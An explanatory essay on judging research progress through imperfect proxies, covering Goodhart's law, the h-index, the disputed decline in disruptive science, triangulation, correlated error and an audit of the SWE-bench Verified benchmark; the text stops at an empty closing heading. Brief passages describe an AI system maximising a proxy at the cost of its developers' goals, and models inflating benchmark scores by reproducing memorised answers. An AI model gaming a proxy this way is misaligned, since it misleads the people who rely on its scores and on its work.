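# Using several measures to judge research progress when each is only a proxy

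## Targets, proxies and progress in research

Universities, funding agencies and governments want to know whether research is advancing, but they can rarely measure progress directly. They rely instead on proxies such as published papers, citations, expert ratings and, in artificial intelligence (AI), results on standard tests. Each proxy is somewhat related to good research, but it can rise while the research stalls or gets worse. Evaluators therefore often use several at once. Whether this makes their judgment more reliable depends on what kinds of errors each proxy has and whether those errors occur together.

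In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that uses its publication count as a proxy for research success and sets out to maximise it. At first, the department's research improves. But the staff have limited time, so they stop spending it on originality and significance, which the count does not measure. They end up publishing many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

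Besides originality and significance, the count ignores whether a paper's result is true, so a false result adds as much to the total as a correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) traces this weakness to the fact that publication counts, citation counts and journal rankings all ignore what a paper says. To judge whether a paper advances knowledge, a reader has to compare its content with what the field knew when it appeared. Citations show that other researchers took notice, and some scholars have proposed tying progress to this kind of impact. The encyclopedia objects that impact shows only that a paper moved the field in some direction, possibly the wrong one.

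### Basic terms

The *target* of an evaluation is what the evaluators want to find out or bring about, such as better understanding of a disease. A *proxy* is something measurable that they use in place of the target. An *indicator* is one of several proxies that they interpret together.

Proxies are hard to avoid. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give several reasons, all of which apply to a grant panel with sixty proposals and money for ten. The panel cannot observe an abstract goal like scientific progress or foresee everything that will follow from a project, but it still has to rank the proposals, which pushes it towards a single scale. However, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less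 faithful to the target.

*Proxy failure* occurs when a proxy moves without the target following, whatever the cause. John and colleagues use the term only for cases in which rewarding or selecting people by the proxy creates pressure that drives the proxy and the goal apart. In *Proxy failures in practice*, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) object that many proxies fail without such pressure. For example, universities count public appearances and citations in policy documents as evidence that their researchers help society. Neither count measures whether the influence did good, and Kapeller and colleagues note that eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s. The size of that audience would have been a bad guide to social benefit even if nobody had manipulated it. The wider sense is more useful for judging research, because a proxy that nobody rewards can still lead an evaluator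 to the wrong conclusion.

Psychologists met the same difficulty early, since they test for traits that no one can observe. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, then set out the idea of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Researchers have no perfect measure of intelligence to check an intelligence test against, so they have to argue for its validity from many pieces of indirect evidence.

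The same idea applies to the *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, gives the example of a benchmark for "intelligence". If the benchmark has high construct validity, a system that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if its construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. Neth also treats benchmarks as proxies, and he uses this to defend critics who are accused of moving the goalposts when they ask for a new test after an AI system has passed the old one. He argues that these critics have often learned something about the proxy, as when a machine that lacked general intelligence turned out to be able to play chess. This defence holds as long as the critic can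 name what the old test missed, because otherwise the claim is impossible to test.

### Random error and bias

More data can remove some of a proxy's error and leave the rest untouched. Suppose a funder asks reviewers to rate a laboratory's work from 0 to 100, and suppose the work deserves 60. Write the rating of reviewer *i* as

X_i = T + b + e_i

where T is the true value, b is a *bias* that all the reviewers share, and e_i is *random error*, which differs independently from reviewer to reviewer and averages out at zero. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n ratings has a random spread of σ/√n around T + b. The spread shrinks as n grows. The bias does not.

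Suppose reviewers overrate well-known laboratories by b = 8 points, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of σ = 12 points. Increasing the panel from 4 reviewers to 144 reduces the random spread of the average from 6 points to 1, but it reduces the typical total error, √(b² + σ²/n), only from 10 points to about 8.1. No number of reviewers will bring that error below 8. The larger panel is also more misleading. If a well-known laboratory's true score is 60, the larger panel's average will be close to 68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66 to 70, which excludes the true score. An average of 68 from the smaller panel would have an interval of about 56 to 80, which includes it.

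Progress is a change between two dates, so it matters whether a measure's bias changes over that time. If reviewers overrate a laboratory by 8 points this year and by 8 points five years later, the bias cancels and the measured change is right on average. If they overrate it by 15 points the second time, the laboratory appears to have improved by 7 points even if its work is no better. An evaluator of progress should therefore worry more about a small bias that drifts than about a large one that stays constant.

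### Three kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes proxies by their relation to the target. He represents a situation as a list of n features that affect how good it is. For a piece of research, these might include originality, rigour and the importance of its question.

A *subset proxy* depends on only some of the features. Neth's example is the department's publication count, which depends on the volume of work but not on anything else that makes the work valuable.

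A *misweighted proxy* covers the right features but combines them wrongly. In Neth's illustration, the true value is αx + βy, but the evaluator does not know the weights α and β and uses x + y instead. For example, a funder might mark originality and rigour accurately out of ten and add the two marks, in a field where rigour matters three times as much as originality. If one laboratory scores 9 for originality and 4 for rigour, and another scores 5 and 7, the totals are 13 and 12, so the first ranks higher. With the correct weights, the totals are 21 and 26, so the second should rank higher.

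A *correlated proxy* shares no feature with the target, and evaluators use it because the two tend to go together. For example, a university may judge its research groups by their grant income. Money is not part of scientific knowledge, but good groups often attract it. This correlation can be real and still depend on conditions the university does not control. If a government triples its spending on one subject, the groups in that subject will suddenly seem to have improved.

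These faults need different fixes. Another indicator can fix a subset proxy if it covers a missing feature, as when the department asks outside experts to rate the originality of its papers. A misweighted proxy needs better weights, and adding indicators only gives the evaluator more weights to get wrong. With a correlated proxy, a second indicator helps if its link to the target would fail under different conditions from the first's. For example, a group's income from industry adds little information to its income from public grants if both depend on which topics are fashionable.

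In practice the kinds overlap. A publication count omits significance, which is also to say that it gives a trivial paper and a landmark paper the same weight. Neth adds that any set of indicators can miss a feature that matters if nobody can measure it.

### Measuring to learn and measuring to steer

Evaluators measure research to learn about it or to steer it. A historian who estimates how fast a field grew wants to learn, and no researcher's salary depends on the answer. A funder that awards grants by publication record wants to steer. John and colleagues describe steering in general terms as a *regulator* with a goal (here the funder) using a proxy to reward or select *agents* (the researchers).

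When indicators are used to learn about research, researchers have no reason to change what they do, and the evaluator's main problem is error. Using several indicators can reduce random error, and an indicator with a different source of bias can reveal a hidden bias. When indicators are used to steer research, researchers respond to them, and a measure that used to track the target may stop doing so because it is rewarded. Extra indicators can help by making it harder to score well without doing good work. For example, a department gains less from publishing the same paper five times if it must also satisfy outside readers. But work that no indicator covers still goes unrewarded, and staff judged on ten indicators have less time for it than staff judged on one.

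A measure introduced to provide information can easily become a means of control. The journal impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, and editors have reason to protect it. Kapeller and colleagues give an example from the journal that published their comment, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints short commentaries alongside its main articles. If the citation database Web of Science classed these commentaries as full articles, they would lower the journal's impact factor. Kapeller and colleagues suspect that the format may survive more because of how the commentaries are classified than because of its value to science.

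Funders also find it hard to stop relying on a familiar measure. *Research assessment* (2024), a post from the University of Regensburg, reports that the guidelines of Germany's main research funder have given a proposal's content priority over the applicant's publication count for 14 years. According to the post, some of the funder's panels seem not to have followed the guidelines.

### What progress in research can mean

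Even with perfect measuring tools, an evaluator would have to decide what to measure. Progress is change for the better by some standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several for science: growth in funding, improvements in training and methods, and advances in knowledge. It counts only advances in knowledge as cognitive progress, because the other improvements can promote such progress without being part of it. It also distinguishes progress from quality. A skilful project can fail to find anything important, while a less competent one finds something important by luck, so rating how well researchers work does not measure how much progress they have made.

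The simplest sense of progress is more output, but Neth's department shows that more output can be worth little. A more demanding sense is better prediction, and some philosophers define progress as a growing capacity to predict and control events. But people can predict events well while understanding them poorly. For centuries, astronomers forecast the positions of the planets with models that put the Earth at the centre.

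A third sense of progress is solving problems, which the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan made central to their accounts. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* explains that this view fits the history of atomic theory well. Niels Bohr's model of the atom was strictly false, but it explained why hydrogen emits radiation only at certain wavelengths, which Ernest Rutherford's earlier model could not. However, solved problems are hard to count. The orbit of Mars is one problem, or infinitely many if each position of the planet counts separately. Scientists can also shorten the list of open problems by declaring one of them meaningless, which may count as progress on Laudan's account. The philosopher Alexander Bird raises the most serious objection, using the example of the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If a theory had explained how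 the blood did this, Oresme would have considered the problem solved without having learned anything true.

Bird holds that science progresses when knowledge accumulates, and that knowledge must be both true and justified, so a lucky guess does not count even if it is correct. Others define progress as an increase in understanding, meaning the ability to explain correctly and predict reliably. Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, adds that the results must be public, so that anyone can use them to understand more. By that standard, a laboratory that keeps a discovery secret has not advanced science, even if its own staff have learned from it.

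Behind these disputes lies a question that matters for every proxy: should evaluators choose a target they can recognise when they reach it? Laudan thought so. He rejected truth as the aim of science partly because scientists can never verify that they have it. Defenders of truth as an aim reply by separating real progress from apparent progress, and Dellsén shows how they make the distinction exact. Let Tr(T, C) be a number between 0 and 1 for how close theory T comes to the truth if the world is as possibility C describes it. Real progress means a higher value for the possibility that is actually the case, which nobody knows for certain. Scientists can only estimate the value from their evidence E, by averaging over all the possibilities according to how probable each one is:

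ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(C_i | E) × Tr(T, C_i)

A new theory seems progressive when this average goes up, but it may not be. Critics of the formula also argue that closeness to the truth varies with the language in which scientists state their theories. Still, the reply to Laudan is good, because a target that no one can observe remains reasonable if there are decent indicators of movement towards it. An evaluator who redefines progress as whatever the indicators measure can no longer notice when they are wrong.

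*Alignment research*, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can progress in one sense but not another. A laboratory can publish more papers and raise its systems' benchmark scores without getting better at predicting how a new system will behave or explaining why. The field also studies proxies. In the model Neth discusses, people cannot write down everything they value, so they set an AI system to maximise a proxy, and the system may do well on the proxy while sacrificing what they wanted. Anyone judging the field's progress must use proxies too, and few fields have a target that is harder to observe.

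## How a measure comes apart from its target

The best-known statements of the problem are two laws from the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated one in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. A government may notice that some quantity of money rises and falls with the wider economy, and try to steer the economy by controlling that quantity. Banks and traders respond by rearranging their assets, which changes the pattern the policy relied on. Goodhart's original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

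The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social programmes, argued that the more weight a number carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The standard example comes from education. If a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers have a reason to drill pupils for the test. The scores then become a poorer guide to what pupils know, which is the only effect Goodhart's law covers, and pupils also learn less of whatever the test leaves out.

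Most people know a shorter version of Goodhart's statement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the number people try to reach, not the goal behind it. The short version is also a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which describes a tendency.

Neither law explains how a measure stops tracking its target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, which often occur together. In the regressional form, an evaluator selects on a noisy score. In the extremal form, the evaluator pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it worked. In the causal form, the evaluator changes the proxy without changing the target. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends.

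### Selecting on noise

Suppose a funder scores research proposals, and each score is

M = G + e

where G is the proposal's true value and e is a random error, independent of G, that averages zero. Measure everything as a distance from the average proposal, so that G also averages zero, and suppose that G and e follow the same distribution and so have equal variances. A proposal scores 4. Its true value is probably lower, because a proposal can reach a high score by being good or by being lucky, and the highest scorers tend to be both. Since G and e contribute to the score in exactly the same way, neither should account for more of the 4 than the other. On average, each accounts for 2, so the best estimate of the true value is 2.

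If the variances differ and both quantities are normally distributed, the estimate is

E[G | M] = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²) × M

where σ_G² and σ_e² are the variances of the true values and the errors. When the errors have a third of the variance of the true values, a score of 4 predicts 3. When they have three times the variance, it predicts only 1.

Harder selection widens the gap. With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring of 10 proposals has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true value of 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of 2.3. The funder now overrates the winner by 2.3 points instead of 1.1, but the winner is also twice as far above average. Noise of this kind therefore makes the funder too optimistic without making its choices worse. (If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, hard selection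 can lose this benefit too.)

The effect can easily look like a change in the research. If new reviewers rescore the winning proposals, they make different errors, and the scores fall towards the true values. A funder that follows last year's ten top laboratories will usually see their scores fall, even if none has got worse. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. The funder can discount high scores using the formula above, or average several measures whose errors are independent, but some error will remain.

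### Leaving the normal range

The formula for noise assumes that the link between score and value stays the same however high the score goes. Often it does not. Suppose the members of a department each publish between one and five papers a year, and the value of a person's yearly work is

V = 10x − 0.5x²

where x is the number of papers. The squared term stands for the care that each extra paper takes away from the others. A dean who knows only the department's records could fit the straight line V = 3.5 + 7x, which is never wrong by more than 1 point between one paper and five. For someone who publishes twenty papers, the line predicts a value of 143.5. The true value is 0.

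In this example, value peaks at ten papers a year and then falls. Pushing staff past that point is *overoptimisation*, which means continuing to pursue a proxy once the target begins to fall. The dean's mistake is hard to detect beforehand because the squared term makes little difference in the range the records cover. More records from that range would make the line more precise but would barely improve the prediction for twenty papers.

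Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases in which the relation between proxy and target changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Readings near the gauge's limit then go with far more damage than lower readings would suggest. An engineer could know exactly how readings relate to damage below the limit and still have no warning of this. Before rewarding extreme scores, an evaluator can at least check whether anyone has compared the proxy with the target at scores that high.

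### Changing the proxy alone

A proxy can also predict the target well even if changing the proxy does not change the target. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results for two of the drugs. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm,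 which the treatment was supposed to prevent, killed 43 of those on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo. The organisers stopped giving patients either drug.

The treatment had worked in every patient by the measure doctors had been using. Damaged heart muscle probably causes both irregular beats and sudden death, so suppressing the beats removes a sign of the damage but leaves the damage in place. That would explain why deaths did not fall, but not why they rose. The drugs must also have harmed the heart, and the extra deaths from disturbed rhythm suggest that they did so by provoking dangerous rhythms.

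Manheim and Garrabrant stress the difference between selecting and intervening. A doctor can still use irregular heartbeats to pick out the patients who need close attention, whatever the cause, but the cause matters when the doctor tries to change the heartbeats. Similarly, a university might notice that its best research groups hold the most seminars. That could help it find other good groups, but if energetic researchers produce both the seminars and the results, ordering every group to hold more seminars will achieve little.

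This failure can happen even when the theory is correct at first. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner correctly models the wind in a region and builds many windmills there, but the windmills slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

### Gaming and leaked answers

The fourth mechanism requires other people with their own goals. John and colleagues describe a 1902 campaign against rats in Hanoi, in which French colonial officials paid a reward for each dead rat and later for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

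AI developers have a similar incentive when they compete on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a bug report in one of 12 public software projects. An AI model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. To build the set, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers per problem, and removed those they considered unfair. Developers then began to quote their scores when they released new models.

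In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised model developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so repairs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

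OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model had trouble with them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, leaving little room for improvement through skill alone.

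The audit also found *contamination*, which means that a model has seen test material during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, for 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI published examples but no estimate of how many points contamination had added to each model's score.

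Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorized answers raise it, but the two effects don't simply cancel, because a model that has memorized the original repair can also supply the function name that a faulty test requires. A rise from 30% to 60% could still come mostly from better programming, but a rise from 80% to 90% would have to come partly from problems that skill alone rarely solves. So the benchmark, like the wind gauge, fails at extreme values.

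The audit doesn't show that any company deliberately trained its models on the answers. Developers routinely train on public code, which included the answers. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this looks more like a change to the proxy alone than like gaming, although a company that benefits from high scores has little reason to search hard for leaks. OpenAI has its own interest in which benchmarks the industry uses, but Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

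### The h-index and scientific awards

Researchers have dealt with measures of this kind for longer than AI developers have. A scientist has an *h-index* of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and universities and funders now use it in hiring, promotion and grant decisions.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested how well the h-index agrees with scientists' judgements of one another. They took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by their number of major awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if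 they are unrelated.

In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then dropped to 0.00 by 2019. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because some large collaborations list every member on every paper. The average τ across all four fields and two citation databases fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

Koltun and Hafner also tested a version called h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index. Its average agreement with awards rose from 0.28 to 0.32 over the same thirty years. The ordinary h-index's agreement with awards still declined when they removed researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so the decline was not limited to the largest collaborations.

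The decline followed the adoption of the index, as Goodhart's law would predict, but Koltun and Hafner did not test whether the use of the index caused it. Physicists have practical reasons to form large collaborations even if nobody counts citations. The data fit a change in conditions at least as well as they fit gaming, since the index worked when papers had a few authors and stopped working when they had a thousand. Both may have played a part, because adding a colleague's name to a paper does not lower an author's h-index but can lower their h-frac.

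Awards are also a proxy. They reflect reputation, and committees usually honour a few individuals even when thousands contributed. If awards undervalue members of large teams, h-frac may agree with them partly because it has the same bias. The study shows that the h-index no longer tracks reputation among highly cited scientists in physics, which is weaker than showing that it no longer tracks good research.

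Citation measures have done better elsewhere. *How Well Do Bibliometric Indicators Correlate With Scientific Eminence*, a comment on a 2016 article by the psychologist Dean Simonton, reanalysed older data on eminent psychologists. It combined several publication and citation measures into one index, and a difference of one standard deviation in that index was associated with a difference of 0.70 standard deviations in reputation. This statistic differs from Kendall's τ, so comparing the two studies does not give the size of the decline. The comment does suggest that the quality of a citation measure depends on the field and period.

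### The dispute over disruptive science

A measure can also go wrong when nobody is trying to improve it. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, asked whether new research still changes the direction of its field. They used the *CD index*, which rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors less relevant, so that later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Take all the papers from the following five years that cite either the paper in question or the works in its reference list. Let F be the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the earlier works. Then

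CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1, for a paper that strengthens existing work, to 1, for one that replaces it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which applied existing theorems to the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes.

Park and colleagues computed the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents also fell. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the averages fell because the number of other works grew. Park and colleagues also found that the ratio of distinct words to total words in titles fell. This fits a decline in new ideas, but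 the ratio also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to papers for which the database listed no references. If a paper has no recorded references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both 0. The index is then F/F, which gives the paper the maximum disruption score of 1 if any later paper cites it. Suppose 30% of a database's entries for 1945 lack references, 5% of those for 2010 do, and every other paper scores 0. The average score would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 only because the records had improved.

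A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the published charts of the index's distribution, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the index's decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They could not tell from the main database which of these papers lacked references, so they had to remove every paper that scored 1, including any whose score was correct. In a second database, where they could check, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references. They looked up 100 such papers by hand, and 93 did cite earlier work.

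Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that 20% of the entries they could match in the second database were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, children's books and 456 guides from the *For Dummies* series. Such entries legitimately have few references, and their share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the original database, which listed the references correctly for 45 of them.

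The two groups also disagree about a simulation. Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and the average index still fell. Park and colleagues reply that the shuffling largely preserves R, so the index has to follow a similar path. When they removed R from the index, it still declined in the real network but not in the shuffled one.

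Holst and colleagues added a control for missing references to the original statistical model, and both sides accept the revised model as a test. In the most useful result of the exchange, Park and colleagues applied it to the original data and still found a fall of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010. They note that this is about the distance between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. It is far smaller than the raw falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. But the model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so we can't tell from the difference how much of the raw fall was due to missing references. Some decline probably remains, but the headline figures of 92% to 100% are much too high.

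*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. This conflicts with Park and colleagues' finding that the number stayed constant. The average disruptiveness of patents could still have fallen, since ordinary patents may have multiplied faster.

The problem with missing references arose because the quality of the records changed over time, so the bias in the CD index changed too. None of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms accounts for this. Nobody hired or funded researchers by their CD index between 1945 and 2010, because the index did not exist.

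### Whether pressure always builds

John and colleagues argue that when people act on an imperfect proxy, pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for the people or things it measures, and some ways of raising it must serve the goal less well than others.

Neth's department met both conditions. A reward meant to encourage careful new studies also encourages researchers to split one study into several papers, which usually takes less work.

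This account holds even when no one cheats. John and colleagues, for example, apply it to addiction. A drug raises the brain's dopamine signal, one of its proxies for value, without providing anything of value. The brain then strengthens the connections that lead to more drug use. The outcome is similar to that of a department that rewards the wrong papers.

John and colleagues limit their claim. Pressure does not guarantee failure, and a proxy may diverge only slightly from its goal. Some proxies are hard to fake because the goal itself produces them, as with signals that only a healthy animal can make. Others stay informative even when inflated. If every teacher raises every grade by the same amount, the ranking of pupils is unchanged. A regulator may also face selection. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things can go bankrupt, whereas a university that does so may carry on for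 decades, so they expect proxy failure to last longest in institutions that face little outside pressure. They also acknowledge that one supporting idea, that failure becomes more likely as systems become more complex, still needs rigorous testing.

The claim has so many exceptions that it is difficult to refute. If a proxy diverges from its target, the divergence can be attributed to the pressure, and if it does not, a constraint can be said to have counteracted the pressure. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the pressure separately, for example by comparing similar universities that attach different amounts of money to the same count. The evidence in this area supports the more modest expectation that rewarding a proxy gives people a reason to find easy ways to raise it, and that their success depends on how many such ways exist.

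In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, the philosopher Tuomas Pernu (2024) argues that John and colleagues lack a fully general account, because whether a proxy fails depends on the wider view an observer takes. Addiction disrupts a person's long-term plans even though the dopamine system is working as it should. By the same reasoning, a department that splits one study into five papers can succeed in getting money while failing its funder.

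Pernu is right that failure is always relative to somebody's goal. But once a funder has stated its goal, whether publication counts track that goal is a matter of fact, regardless of whether the department is satisfied. His point is more useful when the funder decides what to do next. If the staff are succeeding by their current rules, the funder will probably gain more by changing those rules than by asking the staff to be more conscientious.

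## What agreement and disagreement between measures show

Any single measure can fail to reflect what it is meant to measure, so evaluators often check one against another. How much they learn from agreement depends on the ways each measure could be wrong. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have worked on this problem in detail because they often cannot run the experiment that would settle a question, such as assigning people at random to drink heavily for thirty years.

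*Triangulation* means answering one question by several methods whose main sources of error are unrelated. The name comes from surveying, where a distance that is hard to measure is worked out from others that are easier. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) define it for questions about causes as strengthening a conclusion by combining approaches whose main biases differ and are, as far as anyone can tell, largely unrelated. They also require researchers to make sure that the approaches address the same question, and to state each approach's main biases and, where possible, the direction of each bias.

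Repeating a study with the same method is not triangulation, because the repeat can have the same bias. Running several statistical analyses on one dataset is not triangulation either, because they share the data's measurement errors and omissions and may therefore agree on a wrong answer. Similarly, a paper count, a citation count and an h-index from one database all share its gaps.

### Biases in opposite directions

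Triangulation works best when the biases push in opposite directions. Lawlor and colleagues describe studies that compare what people with bowel cancer and a control group report about their past exposure to a suspected cause. If the controls come from the general population, the patients may over-report their exposure because they have more reason to search their memories for an explanation, which would exaggerate the link. If the controls have different cancers, they probably over-report too, so that bias is smaller. But the suspected cause may also have contributed to their cancers, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

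Suppose both comparisons show a link. Over-reporting could explain the link in the general population, but it is a poor explanation among cancer patients, where the main bias would tend to hide a link. If both comparisons had exaggerated the link, they could have agreed and both been wrong.

Two measures with opposite biases can also bound the true value. Suppose a laboratory's staff, who probably overrate its work, estimate that it has improved by 10 points, and a competitor, who probably underrates it, estimates 4. If both assumptions about bias are right, the true improvement lies between 4 and 10. However, the competitor may also benefit from the laboratory's reputation, for example because both depend on the same grant programme, in which case both estimates could be too high.

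### The argument from agreement

Suppose outside experts rate a laboratory's work more highly than they did five years ago, more of its results hold up when others repeat them, and more researchers use its methods. A funder might argue as follows:

1. Each indicator is more likely to rise if the research has improved than if it has not.
2. The errors in the indicators are unrelated.
3. The funder did not pick these indicators because they agreed.
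4. Their agreement therefore supports the conclusion that the research has improved.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show how much support agreement gives when the premises hold. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. These ratios multiply if the errors are independent, meaning that someone who knew whether the hypothesis was true would learn nothing about one result from another. Suppose the funder starts with even odds that the research has improved, and each indicator is three times as likely to rise if it has as if it has not. One rising indicator makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three make them 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three repeat the same information, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

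The calculation depends on each indicator carrying some information about the target. An indicator that is equally likely to rise whether or not the target does has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying a hundred such ratios still gives 1. The funder can test an indicator by checking whether it distinguished, at the time, between laboratories whose work has since held up and those whose work has failed.

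If several theoretical models with different assumptions give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one of those assumptions. But Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that such agreement does not support the result empirically unless something also links the models to observations.

### Correlated error

Measures can look different and still share their errors. To find out whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers could run a trial of statins, which lower it, and also compare people born with different variants of the gene for the enzyme that statins block. Lawlor and colleagues advise against treating these two studies as separate support. Statins may also change other fats in the blood, and the gene variants probably do the same. If those fats affect the heart, researchers will wrongly attribute their effect to LDL cholesterol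 in both studies. A better second study would use variants that lower LDL cholesterol by another route.

Agreement between two measures can still be good evidence when they share an assumption, provided the assumption is secure. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods rest on entirely separate theories. But results from two microscopes that both depend on the wave theory of light can still support each other, because that theory is well established. An evaluator should look for shared assumptions that could plausibly be false.

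*Correlated error* is error that several indicators share, so that they go wrong together. Suppose k measures each have an error variance of s², and the errors of any two measures have a correlation of r. The error in their average then has the variance

s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If r is 0, the variance is s²/k, and adding measures can make it as small as the evaluator wants. If r is positive, the variance never falls below rs², however many measures are added.

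For the funder whose proposals have true values and errors of equal variance, a single score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. If four measures with independent errors average 4, the error variance falls to a quarter and the predicted value rises to 3.2. If the four errors have a correlation of 0.5, the prediction is only 2.46. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of measures would not raise it above 2.67, the prediction from two independent measures.

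The formula also shows why opposite biases are useful. If one measure tends to be too high when another is too low, so that their errors have a correlation of −0.5, the average of the two is as accurate as the average of four independent measures.

Shared errors make two measures agree more closely. Suppose each measure's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two scores for a proposal has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the first figure falls to 0.45 and the second rises to 0.97. A funder who sees the closer agreement may trust the measures more, even though their average is less accurate.

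The funder cannot work out r from the agreement alone, because measures also agree when they both track true value. If two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.75, true value may account for three-quarters of the variation in each, with the errors unrelated. It may also account for only half, with shared error accounting for another quarter. To tell these cases apart, the funder needs to know how much the measures agree when they should not.

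### Choosing indicators that agree

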